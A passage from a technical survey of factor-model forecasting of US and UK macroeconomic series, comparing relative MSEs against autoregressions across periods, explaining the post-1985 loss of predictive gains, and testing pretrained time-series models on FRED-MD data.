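Stock and Watson extracted factors from 215 monthly US series and used them to forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes. They made their first forecasts in January 1970, with about ten years of data, and repeated this each month to the end of 1998, re-estimating everything on an expanding window. The benchmark was a direct autoregression in which the BIC chose up to six lags. In the main factor model, the BIC also chose up to four factors and how many months of each to include.

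The table shows the results for real activity, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column is the weight that the factor forecast would get in the best combination with the autoregression.

| Series | Relative MSE, 6 months | Relative MSE, 12 months | Relative MSE, 24 months | Weight on factor forecast, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.69 | 0.57 (0.27) | 0.57 | 0.76 (0.13) |
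| Personal income less transfers | 0.77 | 0.77 (0.14) | 0.70 | 0.76 (0.13) |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.63 | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.66 | 0.99 (0.15) |
| Employment | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.13) | 0.82 | 0.63 (0.18) |

The autoregression had an RMSE of 4.9 percentage points for twelve-month growth in industrial production. A relative MSE of 0.57 corresponds to an RMSE of 3.7 points.

The standard errors are large because the twelve-month forecasts overlap and the test covers only about 28 separate years. The 43 percent reduction for production is 1.6 standard errors from zero, and only the reduction for sales is more than two standard errors from zero. The weights on the factor forecasts are more informative. For production, the weight is almost six standard errors above zero, so the factor forecast clearly contained information that the autoregression lacked. It is also two standard errors above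 0.5, the weight at which the two forecasts would have equal MSEs. For employment, the weight is well above zero but less than one standard error above 0.5.

The factors also did well against a stronger competitor, a model using eleven leading indicators such as building permits and the spread between long and short interest rates. Stock and Watson had earlier picked these indicators partly for how well they had forecast over the previous two decades, so the model had the benefit of hindsight. Even so, its relative MSEs at twelve months were between 0.82 and 0.97, and at 24 months it was worse than the autoregression for all four series.

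Prices were a different matter. The next table gives twelve-month relative MSEs for three versions of the factor model.

| Series | BIC-chosen factors and own lags | One factor and own lags | BIC-chosen factors, no own lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.64 (0.15) | 1.30 (0.16) |
| Consumer prices less food and energy | 0.84 (0.15) | 0.71 (0.17) | 1.55 (0.31) |
| Consumption deflator | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.77 (0.12) | 1.40 (0.16) |
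| Producer prices | 0.83 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.16) | 2.40 (0.88) |

For consumer prices, the combination weight was 1.14 (0.14) with one factor and own lags but 0.34 (0.08) without own lags. For real activity, leaving out own lags made little difference.

The definition of the target probably explains the contrast. For prices, Stock and Watson forecast average inflation over the next year minus this month's inflation. If underlying inflation is 3 percent and a jump in gasoline prices pushes this month's figure to 6 percent, the target is about −3. The series' own latest change signals the coming reversal, but factors that average over 215 series mostly miss it.

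The first column of the price table is the fairest guide to what a forecaster could have achieved, because nobody in 1970 knew that one factor would work best. The benchmark for prices was somewhat weak because it allowed at most six lags, but that would explain only part of the gain for consumer prices. For real activity, using average growth as the target favored the factors, as explained earlier.

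All of the data were revised figures from May 1999, but this seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In *Real-Time Factor Model Forecasting and the Effects of Instability*, Clements (2014) repeated his own comparison using the data vintages available at each date, and the median RMSE ratio for real activity one quarter ahead rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. He also describes a test by Bernanke and Boivin over 1970 to 1998. They found modest gains with 78 series, whether or not the data were revised, and large gains with Stock and Watson's 215 series. They suggested that the number of series mattered more than the revisions.

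### Replications

Artis, Banerjee and Marcellino (2001), in *Factor forecasts for the UK*, applied the same method to 81 monthly British series, with forecasts from 1985 to early 1998. The main factor model had twelve-month relative MSEs of 0.90 for industrial production, 0.80 for retail sales and 0.78 for unemployment. The standard errors were 0.17, 0.21 and 0.10, so only the unemployment result is clearly different from 1. A vector autoregression with just three series did better for unemployment, at 0.70.

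For British consumer prices, the most accurate of 33 methods cut the MSE by 40 to 59 percent, depending on the horizon. It used one factor and added the latest forecast error to each new forecast. The second most accurate method was often an autoregression in second differences, which uses no factors but adapts quickly when average inflation changes. Much of the gain may therefore have come from adapting to lower inflation. For share prices, no method beat the autoregression.

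Other results were mixed. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* reports that factors improved short-horizon forecasts of output and investment growth but did not extend the horizon over which forecasts had any value. Clements cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which factor models were only slightly better than other models on average. He also calculates from Faust and Wright's real-time results for 1980 to 2000 that a factor model's forecasts of US output growth were 30 percent worse than an autoregression's one quarter ahead and 10 percent worse four quarters ahead. Its inflation forecasts were about 10 percent better at both horizons.

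### The break in the mid-1980s

Studies that start in 1970 and studies that start in the 1980s disagree because the gains changed over time. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico measured the change in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (2009), using 131 monthly US series. They forecast nine of the series with an autoregression and with the same autoregression plus factors, estimating both on the latest ten years of data. They compared the forecasts for 1971 to 1984 with those for 1985 to 2002, during the Great Moderation, when output and inflation were much steadier.

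They report each MSE relative to a naive forecast. Dividing the factor model's figure by the autoregression's gives the relative MSEs below.

| Series | 1 month, 1971–84 | 1 month, 1985–2002 | 12 months, 1971–84 | 12 months, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Employment | 0.78 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
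| Personal income | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Consumer prices | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Producer prices | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.41 |

Before 1985, adding factors roughly halved the MSE of twelve-month-ahead forecasts for industrial production and consumer prices, but afterwards it made both forecasts worse. The gains one month ahead held up better, especially for consumer prices and unemployment.

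A single average over both periods hides this. Errors were much larger before 1985, so those 14 years account for about 82 percent of the naive forecast's total squared error for consumer prices and 75 percent for industrial production. The factor model's relative MSE for consumer prices over the full sample was 0.65, which suggests a large and lasting gain even though there had been none in the last 18 years. Stock and Watson's test from 1970 to 1998 has the same problem.

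The result doesn't seem to depend on choosing 1985 as the break date. D'Agostino and colleagues note that Rossi and Sekhposyan, who searched for the date instead of assuming one, also found a decline around the mid-1980s.

Professional forecasters also lost their advantage over the naive forecast. For inflation four quarters ahead, the Federal Reserve staff's MSE was 0.23 times the naive forecast's from 1975 to 1984 and 1.18 times from 1985 to 1999. The ratio for the Survey of Professional Forecasters rose from 0.32 to 1.82. These forecasters use judgment as well as models, so the decline can't be due only to a flaw in factor models. D'Agostino and Giannone (2006) found in *Comparing Alternative Predictors Based on Large-Panel Factor Models* that static and dynamic methods of extracting the factors gave highly correlated forecasts, so a different method probably wouldn't have helped either.

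The later figures are about what one would expect if the factors no longer predicted anything. By the earlier formula for overlapping twelve-month forecasts, estimating coefficients on three persistent factors from 120 months of data raises the MSE by about 20 percent. Three useless factors would therefore produce a relative MSE of about 1.2, close to the 1.24 for production and employment. But the factors could still have had slight predictive value after 1985, because the estimation error from such a short window would have hidden it.

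### Smaller shocks or different relationships

Smaller shocks don't by themselves remove a factor model's advantage, so the simplest explanation, that the economy became calmer, is incomplete. If every shock shrinks by the same proportion, the MSEs of the factor and univariate forecasts shrink together and their ratio stays the same.

The ratio does change if only the common shocks shrink. In the earlier example, with a factor persistence of 0.9 and an R-squared of 0.5, halving the size of the factor's shocks lowers the R-squared to 0.2 and the one-month gain over the ARMA forecast from 17 to 10 percent. But the gain for the twelve-month average rises slightly, from 15 to 18 percent, whereas the twelve-month gains in the US data fell sharply.

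D'Agostino and colleagues tested this explanation by simulation. For each period, they estimated a vector autoregression containing three factors and the series to be forecast. They then generated artificial data with the coefficients from one period and the shock variances from the other. The table shows the model's MSE relative to the naive forecast.

| Coefficients from | Shock variances from | Consumer prices | Industrial production | Employment | Producer prices |
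|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1985 | Before 1985 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| After 1985 | After 1985 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Before 1985 | After 1985 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| After 1985 | Before 1985 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The model forecasts consumer prices, production and employment well with the earlier coefficients and poorly with the later ones, whether the shocks are the earlier ones or the later, smaller ones. Changed relationships therefore explain most of the decline for these series. Producer price forecasts, however, worsen only when the later coefficients are combined with the later shocks. The simulation also fails for unemployment, where the model is no better than the naive forecast even with the earlier coefficients.

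The changes were mainly in the relationships between series. For industrial production twelve months ahead, the autoregression's MSE relative to the naive forecast rose only from 0.95 to 0.98, while the factor model's rose from 0.43 to 1.22.

In an earlier version of the paper, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006) attributed a large part of the decline in forecasting performance for real activity to the yield curve, the gap between long and short interest rates. It had predicted output well but stopped doing so. In Stock and Watson's study, almost all of the gain for industrial production had come with the second factor, which tracked interest rate spreads among other things. For inflation, measures of real activity had been the best predictors before 1985, but afterwards no single series beat the naive forecast. In the abstract of another version, Giannone, D'Agostino and Surico identify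 housing as the sector that lost its predictive power for inflation.

Monetary policy may be the reason. Suppose a strong economy would normally raise inflation a year later. If the central bank expects this and raises interest rates by just enough to prevent it, inflation doesn't change, and a regression will find that economic strength doesn't predict inflation. The factor is then useless to the forecaster because the central bank has already acted on the same information. The 2006 version cites Benati and Mumtaz, whose findings fit this explanation: UK inflation became far less predictable after the country adopted an inflation target in 1992.

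The evidence that policy was the cause is still circumstantial. The simulation shows that coefficients changed but not why, and the 2006 version describes both good policy and good luck as consistent with the calmer economy. The policy argument is also easier to make for inflation than for industrial production, whose twelve-month forecasts deteriorated even more.

### Unstable loadings

A factor model can also fail because its loadings change. Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, tested for this in a panel of 144 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2006, with a possible break in 1984. They found evidence of instability in the loadings, the factor dynamics and the idiosyncratic components. Even so, their forecasting equations fitted the years after 1984 best when they estimated the factors on the full sample and the coefficients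 on those years alone.

This makes sense if the loadings change independently. Suppose 120 series all have a loading of 0.4, and then half the loadings rise to 0.5 and half fall to 0.3. The average loading is still 0.4, so averaging the series recovers the factor as well as before. But each series now needs a different coefficient in its forecasting equation than it did before.

A change of that size raises the forecast error only slightly. With a factor persistence of 0.9 and white-noise idiosyncratic components, the correct coefficient for a series whose loading fell to 0.3 is 0.27, and the old one is 0.36. Using the old one adds 0.09², or 0.008, to an MSE of roughly 0.9. The loss is much larger if the relationship disappears. In a regression on the factor alone, a coefficient of b lowers the MSE by b² times the factor's variance while the relationship holds. If the true coefficient falls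 to zero and the forecaster keeps using b, it raises the MSE by the same amount, so a 10-point gain becomes a 10-point loss.

Clements tried dropping old data from the forecasting equations in real time, using 51 quarterly series and forecasts from 1996 to 2011. When he estimated the factor equations only on data from 1985 onwards, the median RMSE ratio for real activity one quarter ahead improved from 0.91 to 0.86. But when he also estimated the autoregressions on the same shorter sample, the ratio was 0.89. The older data had made both models less accurate, so dropping them improved the factor model's relative accuracy only slightly.

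### Gains that come mostly in recessions

The US had three recessions from 1971 to 1984, lasting 38 months in all, and two mild ones from 1985 to 2002, lasting 16 months. This difference could account for part of the decline even if no coefficient had changed.

Leaving out a factor adds, on average, b²f_t² to the squared forecast error in month t, where b is the factor's coefficient and f_t is its distance from its mean. In a recession the factor might be three standard deviations below its mean, and leaving it out then adds as much squared error in one month as it would in nine months at one standard deviation. A test period with few recessions will therefore show a small gain from including the factor, which may be too small to offset the error from estimating the coefficients.

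Clements's results support this. Over his whole test period, the median RMSE ratio for real activity is 0.91, or a relative MSE of about 0.83. When the years from 2008 onward are excluded, the ratio is 1.05, or a relative MSE of about 1.10. Prices and other nominal series showed no gain with or without those years.

His forecasts of GDP show how few quarters can produce such a result. In the third quarter of 2008, GDP fell by almost 1 percent. The factor model predicted a fall of about half that size, while the autoregression predicted growth of about 0.5 percent. In the next quarter GDP fell by more than 2 percent, while the factor model predicted a fall of about 0.5 percent and the autoregression predicted growth of about 0.3 percent. The factor model was closer again in early 2009. But it kept predicting a contraction for two quarters after growth resumed, and the autoregression was more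 accurate from the second quarter of 2009 to early 2011.

Clements also asked why the factors helped so little in normal times. When he gave the model the actual future values of the factors, its RMSE for real activity was around 20 percent lower, even outside the crisis. So the factors still explained the series, but forecasters couldn't predict the factors well enough to benefit.

Changed relationships and a lack of recessions probably both reduced the gains. The lack of recessions can explain why gains shrank for output and employment, but it is less convincing for consumer prices, whose twelve-month relative MSE rose from 0.51 to 1.08. For consumer prices, the simulation suggests that coefficients changed.

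### Shifts in the mean

The average level of a series can also change, as it did for inflation after the early 1980s. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2012) argue in *Forecasting by factors, by variables, or both?* that such location shifts are the main cause of forecast failure, and that they bias both factor and univariate forecasts.

To see why, write the forecasting equation in terms of distances from the mean:

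x_{t+1} = δ + b(f_t − κ) + c(x_t − δ) + error,

where δ is the mean of the series and κ is the mean of the factor. Suppose that after the forecaster has estimated the equation, the means shift to δ* and κ*. On average, the outcome then differs from the factor forecast by

(1 − c)(δ* − δ) − b(κ* − κ).

Castle and colleagues show that an AR(1) forecast made just before the shift has exactly the same average error as the factor model's forecast. The factors can't help because neither they nor the series have moved by then. Changes in b or c matter less for the bias, because the error they add averages zero as long as the means don't change, but they still raise the MSE.

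The two models behave differently after the first month. In the example with an R-squared of 0.5, a φ of 0.9 and white-noise idiosyncratic components, b is 0.9, c is zero, and the best AR(1) has a coefficient of 0.45. The table gives the average error when the mean of the series falls by 2 in two separate cases, one where the cause is specific to the series and one where the mean of the factor has fallen by 2.

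| Cause of the fall | First month, both models | Later, factor model | Later, AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the series | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Fall in the factor | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

The autoregression partly adapts to a change in a series, whatever the cause, because its forecast starts from the latest value. The factor model adapts almost completely if the factor has moved, but not at all if it hasn't. This may be why factors helped forecast output in 2008, when the whole economy turned down.

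A location shift hurts both models equally in the first month, so it moves the relative MSE toward 1. The shift alone can't explain a relative MSE of 1.24. For the ratio to exceed 1, the factor model must forecast worse than the autoregression, either because it has useless coefficients or because it adapts more slowly.

### Protecting a forecast

The simplest protection against a shift in the mean is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the forecasts have been too high by 2, the correction lowers the next one by 2. But it also carries over last month's random error. If σ² is the variance of the random error and B is the bias, the MSE is σ² + B² without the correction and 2σ² with it. The correction therefore lowers the MSE only if the bias is larger than the typical random error. In the example, σ² is 1.19 and B is −2, so the correction lowers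 the factor model's MSE from 5.19 to 2.38. Without a shift, it would double the MSE from 1.19 to 2.38.

Adding the average of the last four errors raises the MSE much less, to 1.25σ², or 1.49, but the forecast takes four months to adjust fully.

Differencing works in a similar way. The forecaster starts from the latest value of the series and predicts only the next change, so an outdated mean drops out of the equation. Castle and colleagues point out that differencing doubles the effect of measurement errors in the latest data.

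A test of intercept correction on US GDP from 2000 to 2011 used 109 quarterly series and forecasts up to eight quarters ahead. From 2007 onwards, the correction roughly halved the RMSE for the level of GDP, whether the model used factors or individual series. For GDP growth, it improved the factor forecasts during the recession but did little before it.

In the British results, intercept correction was part of the best method for consumer prices at every horizon, but it raised the main factor model's relative MSE for industrial production twelve months ahead from 0.90 to 1.60. The relative MSE was even higher, at 7.97, when Artis and colleagues differenced the autoregression for production a second time. These corrections are therefore best reserved for series whose recent forecast errors have been large and in the same direction.

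Neither correction helps when a factor has stopped predicting. Giving each predictor little influence is a better safeguard. D'Agostino and colleagues also averaged 130 forecasts, each from an autoregression with one other series added. Before 1985, this average's twelve-month MSE was about 25 percent below the plain autoregression's for consumer prices and industrial production, a reduction about half as large as the factor model's. After 1985, the factor model did worse than the autoregression for seven of the nine series, while the average did slightly better than the autoregression for seven of the nine.

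## Results across large panels in recent data

*MACROCAST*, by Carriero and colleagues, includes the broadest recent test of factor models on US data, with forecasts of 123 FRED-MD series from August 1999 to December 2024. For the typical series, their factor model was slightly more accurate than the AR(1) benchmark one month ahead and slightly less accurate from three months onward.

### A real-time test on 123 series

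Each month, Carriero and colleagues re-estimated every model on all the data in the vintage published that month. Their factor model was a direct factor-augmented autoregression with up to eight factors and BIC-chosen lags. They excluded forecasts for January to June 2020, which left about 300 forecasts per series at each horizon.

The median RMSE ratio of the factor model to the AR(1) was 0.979 at one month, 1.004 at three months and 1.007 at twelve. The corresponding relative MSEs are 0.958, 1.008 and 1.014.

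Several features of the design affect how to read these numbers. A vintage contains data only up to the previous month, so "one month ahead" means two months after the latest observation. The target is the value in a single month, so the factors have less to predict at long horizons than they would if the target were an average. The factor model can also use several lags of the target series while the benchmark uses one, so some of its gain may come from the extra lags rather than the factors.

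The medians are close to what the earlier formulas imply. For a series with an R-squared of 0.1 and a factor with a persistence of 0.9, knowing the factor lowers the MSE two months ahead by 6 percent relative to an iterated AR(1), while an ARMA model lowers it by 2 percent without any factor. Estimating eight factor coefficients from 480 to 790 months of data raises the MSE by between 1.0 and 1.7 percent. At the twelve-month horizon, the factor adds almost no predictive power, so mainly the estimation error remains, which is consistent with the median loss of 1.4 percent.

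The medians hide large differences between types of series. The table gives the factor model's median relative MSE in each group.

| Group | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Labor market | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Prices | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consumption and inventories | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Output and income | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
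| Money and credit | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

The groups are not perfectly clean. Three consumption price indexes are in the output group, and real personal income is among the prices.

### Why payrolls gain and interest rates lose

The factor model's RMSE ratio for payroll employment was 0.873 at one month, which is a relative MSE of 0.76. Payrolls probably respond late to the factor, which makes today's factor more useful for predicting them. Industrial production moves earlier in the cycle, and its relative MSE was 0.94, a smaller improvement despite its high R-squared.

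The weakness of the AR(1) benchmark may matter just as much. In the example with an R-squared of 0.5 and a factor persistence of 0.9, the MSE two months after the latest data is 1.75 for an iterated AR(1), 1.54 for an ARMA model and 1.34 when the factor is known. Knowing the factor lowers the MSE by 23 percent relative to the AR(1), about the same as for payrolls, but the ARMA model achieves about half of that reduction using only the series' own past.

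The pandemic may also have made the AR(1) forecasts worse. Carriero and colleagues excluded the worst months when evaluating forecasts but don't describe excluding them when estimating the models. Suppose monthly payroll growth normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and an autocorrelation of 0.6. Adding changes of about −1, −14, 2 and 3.5 percent for March to June 2020 to 60 years of such data lowers the least-squares coefficient from 0.6 to below 0.1. An AR(1) estimated this way would give last month's growth almost no weight, which would make competing models look better by comparison.

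The factor model did worst relative to the AR(1) on the federal funds rate. Its RMSE was 1.576 times the AR(1)'s at one month, so its MSE was almost two and a half times as large. The RMSE ratio fell to 1.130 at three months and 1.038 at twelve.

The likely cause is that the rate was near zero for about nine of the 25 years. The model forecasts the monthly change in the rate, and over earlier decades the Federal Reserve usually cut rates when the economy was weak. A regression estimated on those decades predicts further cuts after 2008, when the rate could barely fall further. An AR(1) predicts almost no change after a month with no change, and that forecast was nearly always right.

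Two other results fit this explanation. Carriero and colleagues also tried a Bayesian vector autoregression, which shrinks its many coefficients heavily but extracts no factors. Its relative MSE for the federal funds rate was still 2.42, so the problem isn't specific to factor extraction. In *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025) let each series respond nonlinearly to the factors, so the response of interest rates can flatten out near zero. In quarterly forecasts from 1992 to 2023, their best model's score for the federal funds rate one quarter ahead was almost 14 percent better than a linear factor model's. When they ended the test in 2007, before rates reached zero, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

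Factor models also forecast other series in the interest and exchange rate group less accurately than univariate models, for more ordinary reasons. Seven of these series are interest rate spreads, which enter the model in levels and are very persistent. If the idiosyncratic part of a spread fades about as slowly as the factor, the spread's current value is almost all a forecaster needs. Exchange rates are close to random walks, so neither method can predict much of their monthly changes, and the factor coefficients only add estimation error.

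Shrinking the factor coefficients would probably have reduced these losses, since it lowered the MSE for nearly every series in Carriero and colleagues' double descent study.

### Five classes of model, and the exception of inflation

A study with a stronger univariate benchmark and a longer test period found much larger gains for real activity. Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, compared 19 methods and several ways of combining them. The methods fall into five classes:

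- univariate models, including an ARMA(1,1), along with an autoregression that adds a few selected predictors;
- autoregressions with factors added;
- models that forecast the factors and the idiosyncratic components separately;
- other methods for large panels, such as averaging up to 20,000 regressions that each use a different small set of series;
- averages of all the forecasts.

The study used 134 monthly US series and forecast seven of them from 1970 to 2014. The models were estimated on a rolling window of about ten years, with the numbers of lags and factors chosen by the BIC. The benchmark was a direct autoregression with lags also chosen by the BIC. For output and employment, the target was average growth over the whole forecast horizon. The data were revised figures rather than real-time vintages.

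The table shows relative MSEs. The small regressions contain 20 predictors each, and the last column weights every forecast by its past accuracy.

| Series | Months ahead | ARMA(1,1) | Autoregression with factors | Average of small regressions | Weighted average of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| | 6 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
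| | 12 | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Employment | 1 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| | 6 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | 12 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| | 6 | 0.87 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 0.99 |
| | 12 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Consumer prices less food and energy | 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| | 6 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 0.98 |
| | 12 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
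| S&P 500 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| | 6 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| | 12 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

In Leroux and colleagues' test, factors lowered the twelve-month MSE for industrial production by 35 percent, but in the real-time test that began in 1999, they raised it by about 5 percent. The results probably differ mainly because the first test includes the years before 1985, when factors predicted output well, and because its target is average growth over the year instead of growth in a single month.

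The forecasting gains for industrial production were larger in recessions. At six months, the best method in recessions had a relative MSE of 0.48, compared with 0.72 for the best method at other times. Both figures overstate the gains because Leroux and colleagues picked the best method after seeing the results. For employment, the best relative MSE at six months was about the same in recessions (0.65) as at other times (0.67).

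Averaging the small regressions, which uses many series but no factors, did as well as or better than the factor model for production and employment. The useful information was therefore in the panel, and principal components were only one way to extract it.

The ranking reversed for changes in inflation. The ARMA(1,1) had the lowest MSE of all the methods from two to eight months ahead, for both price indexes. At three months, its relative MSE for consumer prices was 0.80, compared with 1.24 for the factor-augmented autoregression. Leroux and colleagues suggest that changes in inflation may be largely unrelated to the other series in the panel, in which case the larger models estimate many coefficients that don't improve the forecasts.

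A simple model of inflation gives a more specific explanation. Let monthly inflation be a slow trend plus noise:

inflation_t = τ_t + e_t, with τ_t = τ_{t−1} + η_t.

The trend τ_t might reflect monetary policy and expectations, and the noise e_t might reflect gasoline prices or sampling error. The change in inflation is then

η_t + e_t − e_{t−1},

which is a first-order moving average, or an ARMA(1,1) with an autoregressive coefficient of zero. If the trend's shocks have a tenth of the variance of the noise, θ is 0.73. The forecast of next month's inflation is a weighted average of past inflation, with a weight of 0.27 on the latest month, 0.20 on the month before, and so on.

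Short autregressions approximate this pattern poorly.

With known coefficients, an AR(1) has a one-month MSE 19 percent above the ARMA model's, an AR(2) 8 percent above and an AR(4) 2 percent above. The BIC tends to choose few lags with only ten years of data, so the ARMA model's actual one-month advantage of 11 to 13 percent is plausible.

The factors miss the trend in inflation because forecasters enter every price series in the panel as a change in inflation. This differencing removes most of the trend and doubles the variance of the noise, so the trend's shocks account for only 5 percent of the variance of each series. If 20 price series share the trend, its eigenvalue is 1.9. Principal components can't detect it because pure noise in a panel of 120 series and 120 months produces eigenvalues up to about 4.

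Models that iterate the factors forward did far worse. They forecast by adding up predicted monthly changes in inflation, so small errors accumulate. At the twelve-month horizon, the relative MSE for consumer prices was 2.95 for a vector autoregression of the factors and 15.8 for one VARMA version.

The same model of inflation explains most of the one-month gain for prices in the real-time test. In this model, the change in inflation two months after the latest data is unpredictable, so the best forecast is no change. An AR(1) has a coefficient of −0.48 on the latest change, so iterating it twice gives a forecast of +0.23 times that change. Predicting no change instead lowers the MSE by 5 percent. The factor model's median gain for prices was 9 percent at one month and zero at three months, when the AR(1)'s mistaken forecast is also close to zero.

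The ARMA model does not always have an advantage, however. Dufour and Stevanović found a univariate ARMA model no better than an autoregression for US consumer prices. In Leroux and colleagues' results, factor forecasts at twelve months had a relative MSE of 0.84, against 1.00 for the ARMA model. Their test includes the years before 1985, when real activity still predicted inflation.

### Another test, and the number of factors

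Rolla and Giovannelli (2022), in *The Forecasting Performance of Factor Models with Martingale Difference errors*, found the same division between real activity and prices. They forecast 123 FRED-MD series from 1976 to 2019, averaging the target over the forecast horizon. Factor models were clearly more accurate than an autoregression with BIC-chosen lags for industrial production, unemployment and payrolls, but tended to be less accurate for prices.

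One alternative to principal components looks for combinations of series whose future values depend on the past, including in nonlinear ways. It was about as accurate as principal components at one month, but more accurate at six and twelve months when a sequence of tests chose the number of factors. These tests usually selected more factors than the other selection rule, which helped for output and the labor market. Fewer factors worked better for prices, especially at longer horizons.

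Chernis and colleagues also found results that favor using few factors in calm periods. They scored joint forecasts of GDP, payrolls, consumer prices and the federal funds rate from 1992 to 2007. One quarter ahead, a linear model with two factors scored about 4 percent better than one with four, and a model with eight scored 2 percent worse. These scores assess the whole predicted distribution, so they are not comparable with relative MSEs. The study has no univariate benchmark.

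### Pretrained models

A pretrained time-series model is a neural network trained on a large collection of other series. The forecaster supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without estimating any coefficients. An AR(1) summarizes that history in one coefficient and the latest value, while a pretrained model can use patterns that span many months.

Carriero and colleagues tested three such models. They used Chronos-2 (120 million parameters) and Moirai2-Small (about 10 million) as released. Moirai2-Small's developers had trained it on 27 billion observations from nine fields. The third model, their own MACROCAST, has one million parameters. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series, then trained it further for each vintage on 2,100 panels. Of these, 900 consist of resampled blocks of the vintage's data, 500 come from simulated vector autoregressions,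 400 from univariate autoregressions and 300 from factor models.

The next table gives the median relative MSE over all 123 series.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.958 | 1.008 | 1.010 | 1.014 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.982 | 1.034 | 1.026 | 1.059 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.004 | 1.006 |
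| MACROCAST | 0.943 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.990 |

At one month, the factor model is about as accurate as the two general-purpose models. MACROCAST does best, but its median gain over the AR(1) is only 6 percent at one month and 1 percent at twelve. Its main strength is that it rarely does badly. It beat the AR(1) for 86 percent of the series at one month and about 75 percent at twelve, and its RMSE ratio at one month was above 1.10 for only about 1 percent of series. At twelve months, the factor model and the vector autoregression had ratios above 1.10 for about a quarter of the series.

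Individual series show no consistent winner. These are relative MSEs at one month, with the median for housing.

| Series | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai2-Small | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Industrial production | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Federal funds rate | 2.48 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
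| Housing | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The factor model was the most accurate of the four for industrial production. All three pretrained models forecast the federal funds rate well, perhaps because they don't apply a fixed coefficient from earlier decades to years when the rate was stuck near zero.

Housing is the clearest case where a model may beat an AR(1) without using other series. Chronos-2's relative MSE for housing fell from 0.78 at one month to 0.58 at twelve, although gains usually shrink with the horizon. Housing starts enter the model as the log of their level. Suppose 90 percent of their variance comes from a component with a persistence of 0.99, and the rest is monthly noise from bad weather and sampling error. The AR(1) coefficient is then 0.89, so an iterated twelve-month forecast keeps 22 percent of today's deviation from the mean, even though it should keep most of the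 persistent part. In this example, an ARMA(1,1) would have a relative MSE of 0.73 at one month and 0.48 at twelve.

Gains over a short autoregression may therefore come from using more of the series' own history, or from information in other series that the network uses without extracting factors. Carriero and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish these sources from each other because it has no ARMA model or long autoregression. MACROCAST trained on whole panels, some of them simulated from factor models, so it may have learned some of the common movements that factors capture.

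Carriero and colleagues note that the larger models' lead in housing could also partly reflect their broader training data, which may include the outcomes.

MACROCAST's gains came at similar times to those of the factor models. It did best around the 2001 recession and the financial crisis, while the AR(1) was hard to beat in the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019. MACROCAST forecast the federal funds rate much better than the AR(1) during the cuts of 2008 and 2009, but did worse in 2022 and 2023, when the rate rose steadily and simple extrapolation worked well.

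Carriero and colleagues describe other recent comparisons with similar results. Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) found that Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression on average on FRED-MD data, with its advantage mostly during crises. Training Chronos-2 further on a short macroeconomic sample made most of its forecasts worse. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2025) found that a hybrid of econometric and pretrained models consistently did better than either kind alone.

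### Other countries

The older Canadian and British results described earlier only partly match the US pattern. In Canada, for example, factors with VARMA dynamics improved forecasts of consumer prices more than forecasts of employment. The weakness of factors in forecasting inflation may therefore partly reflect US data, or the periods and benchmarks that the US studies used.

### Gains and losses by type of series

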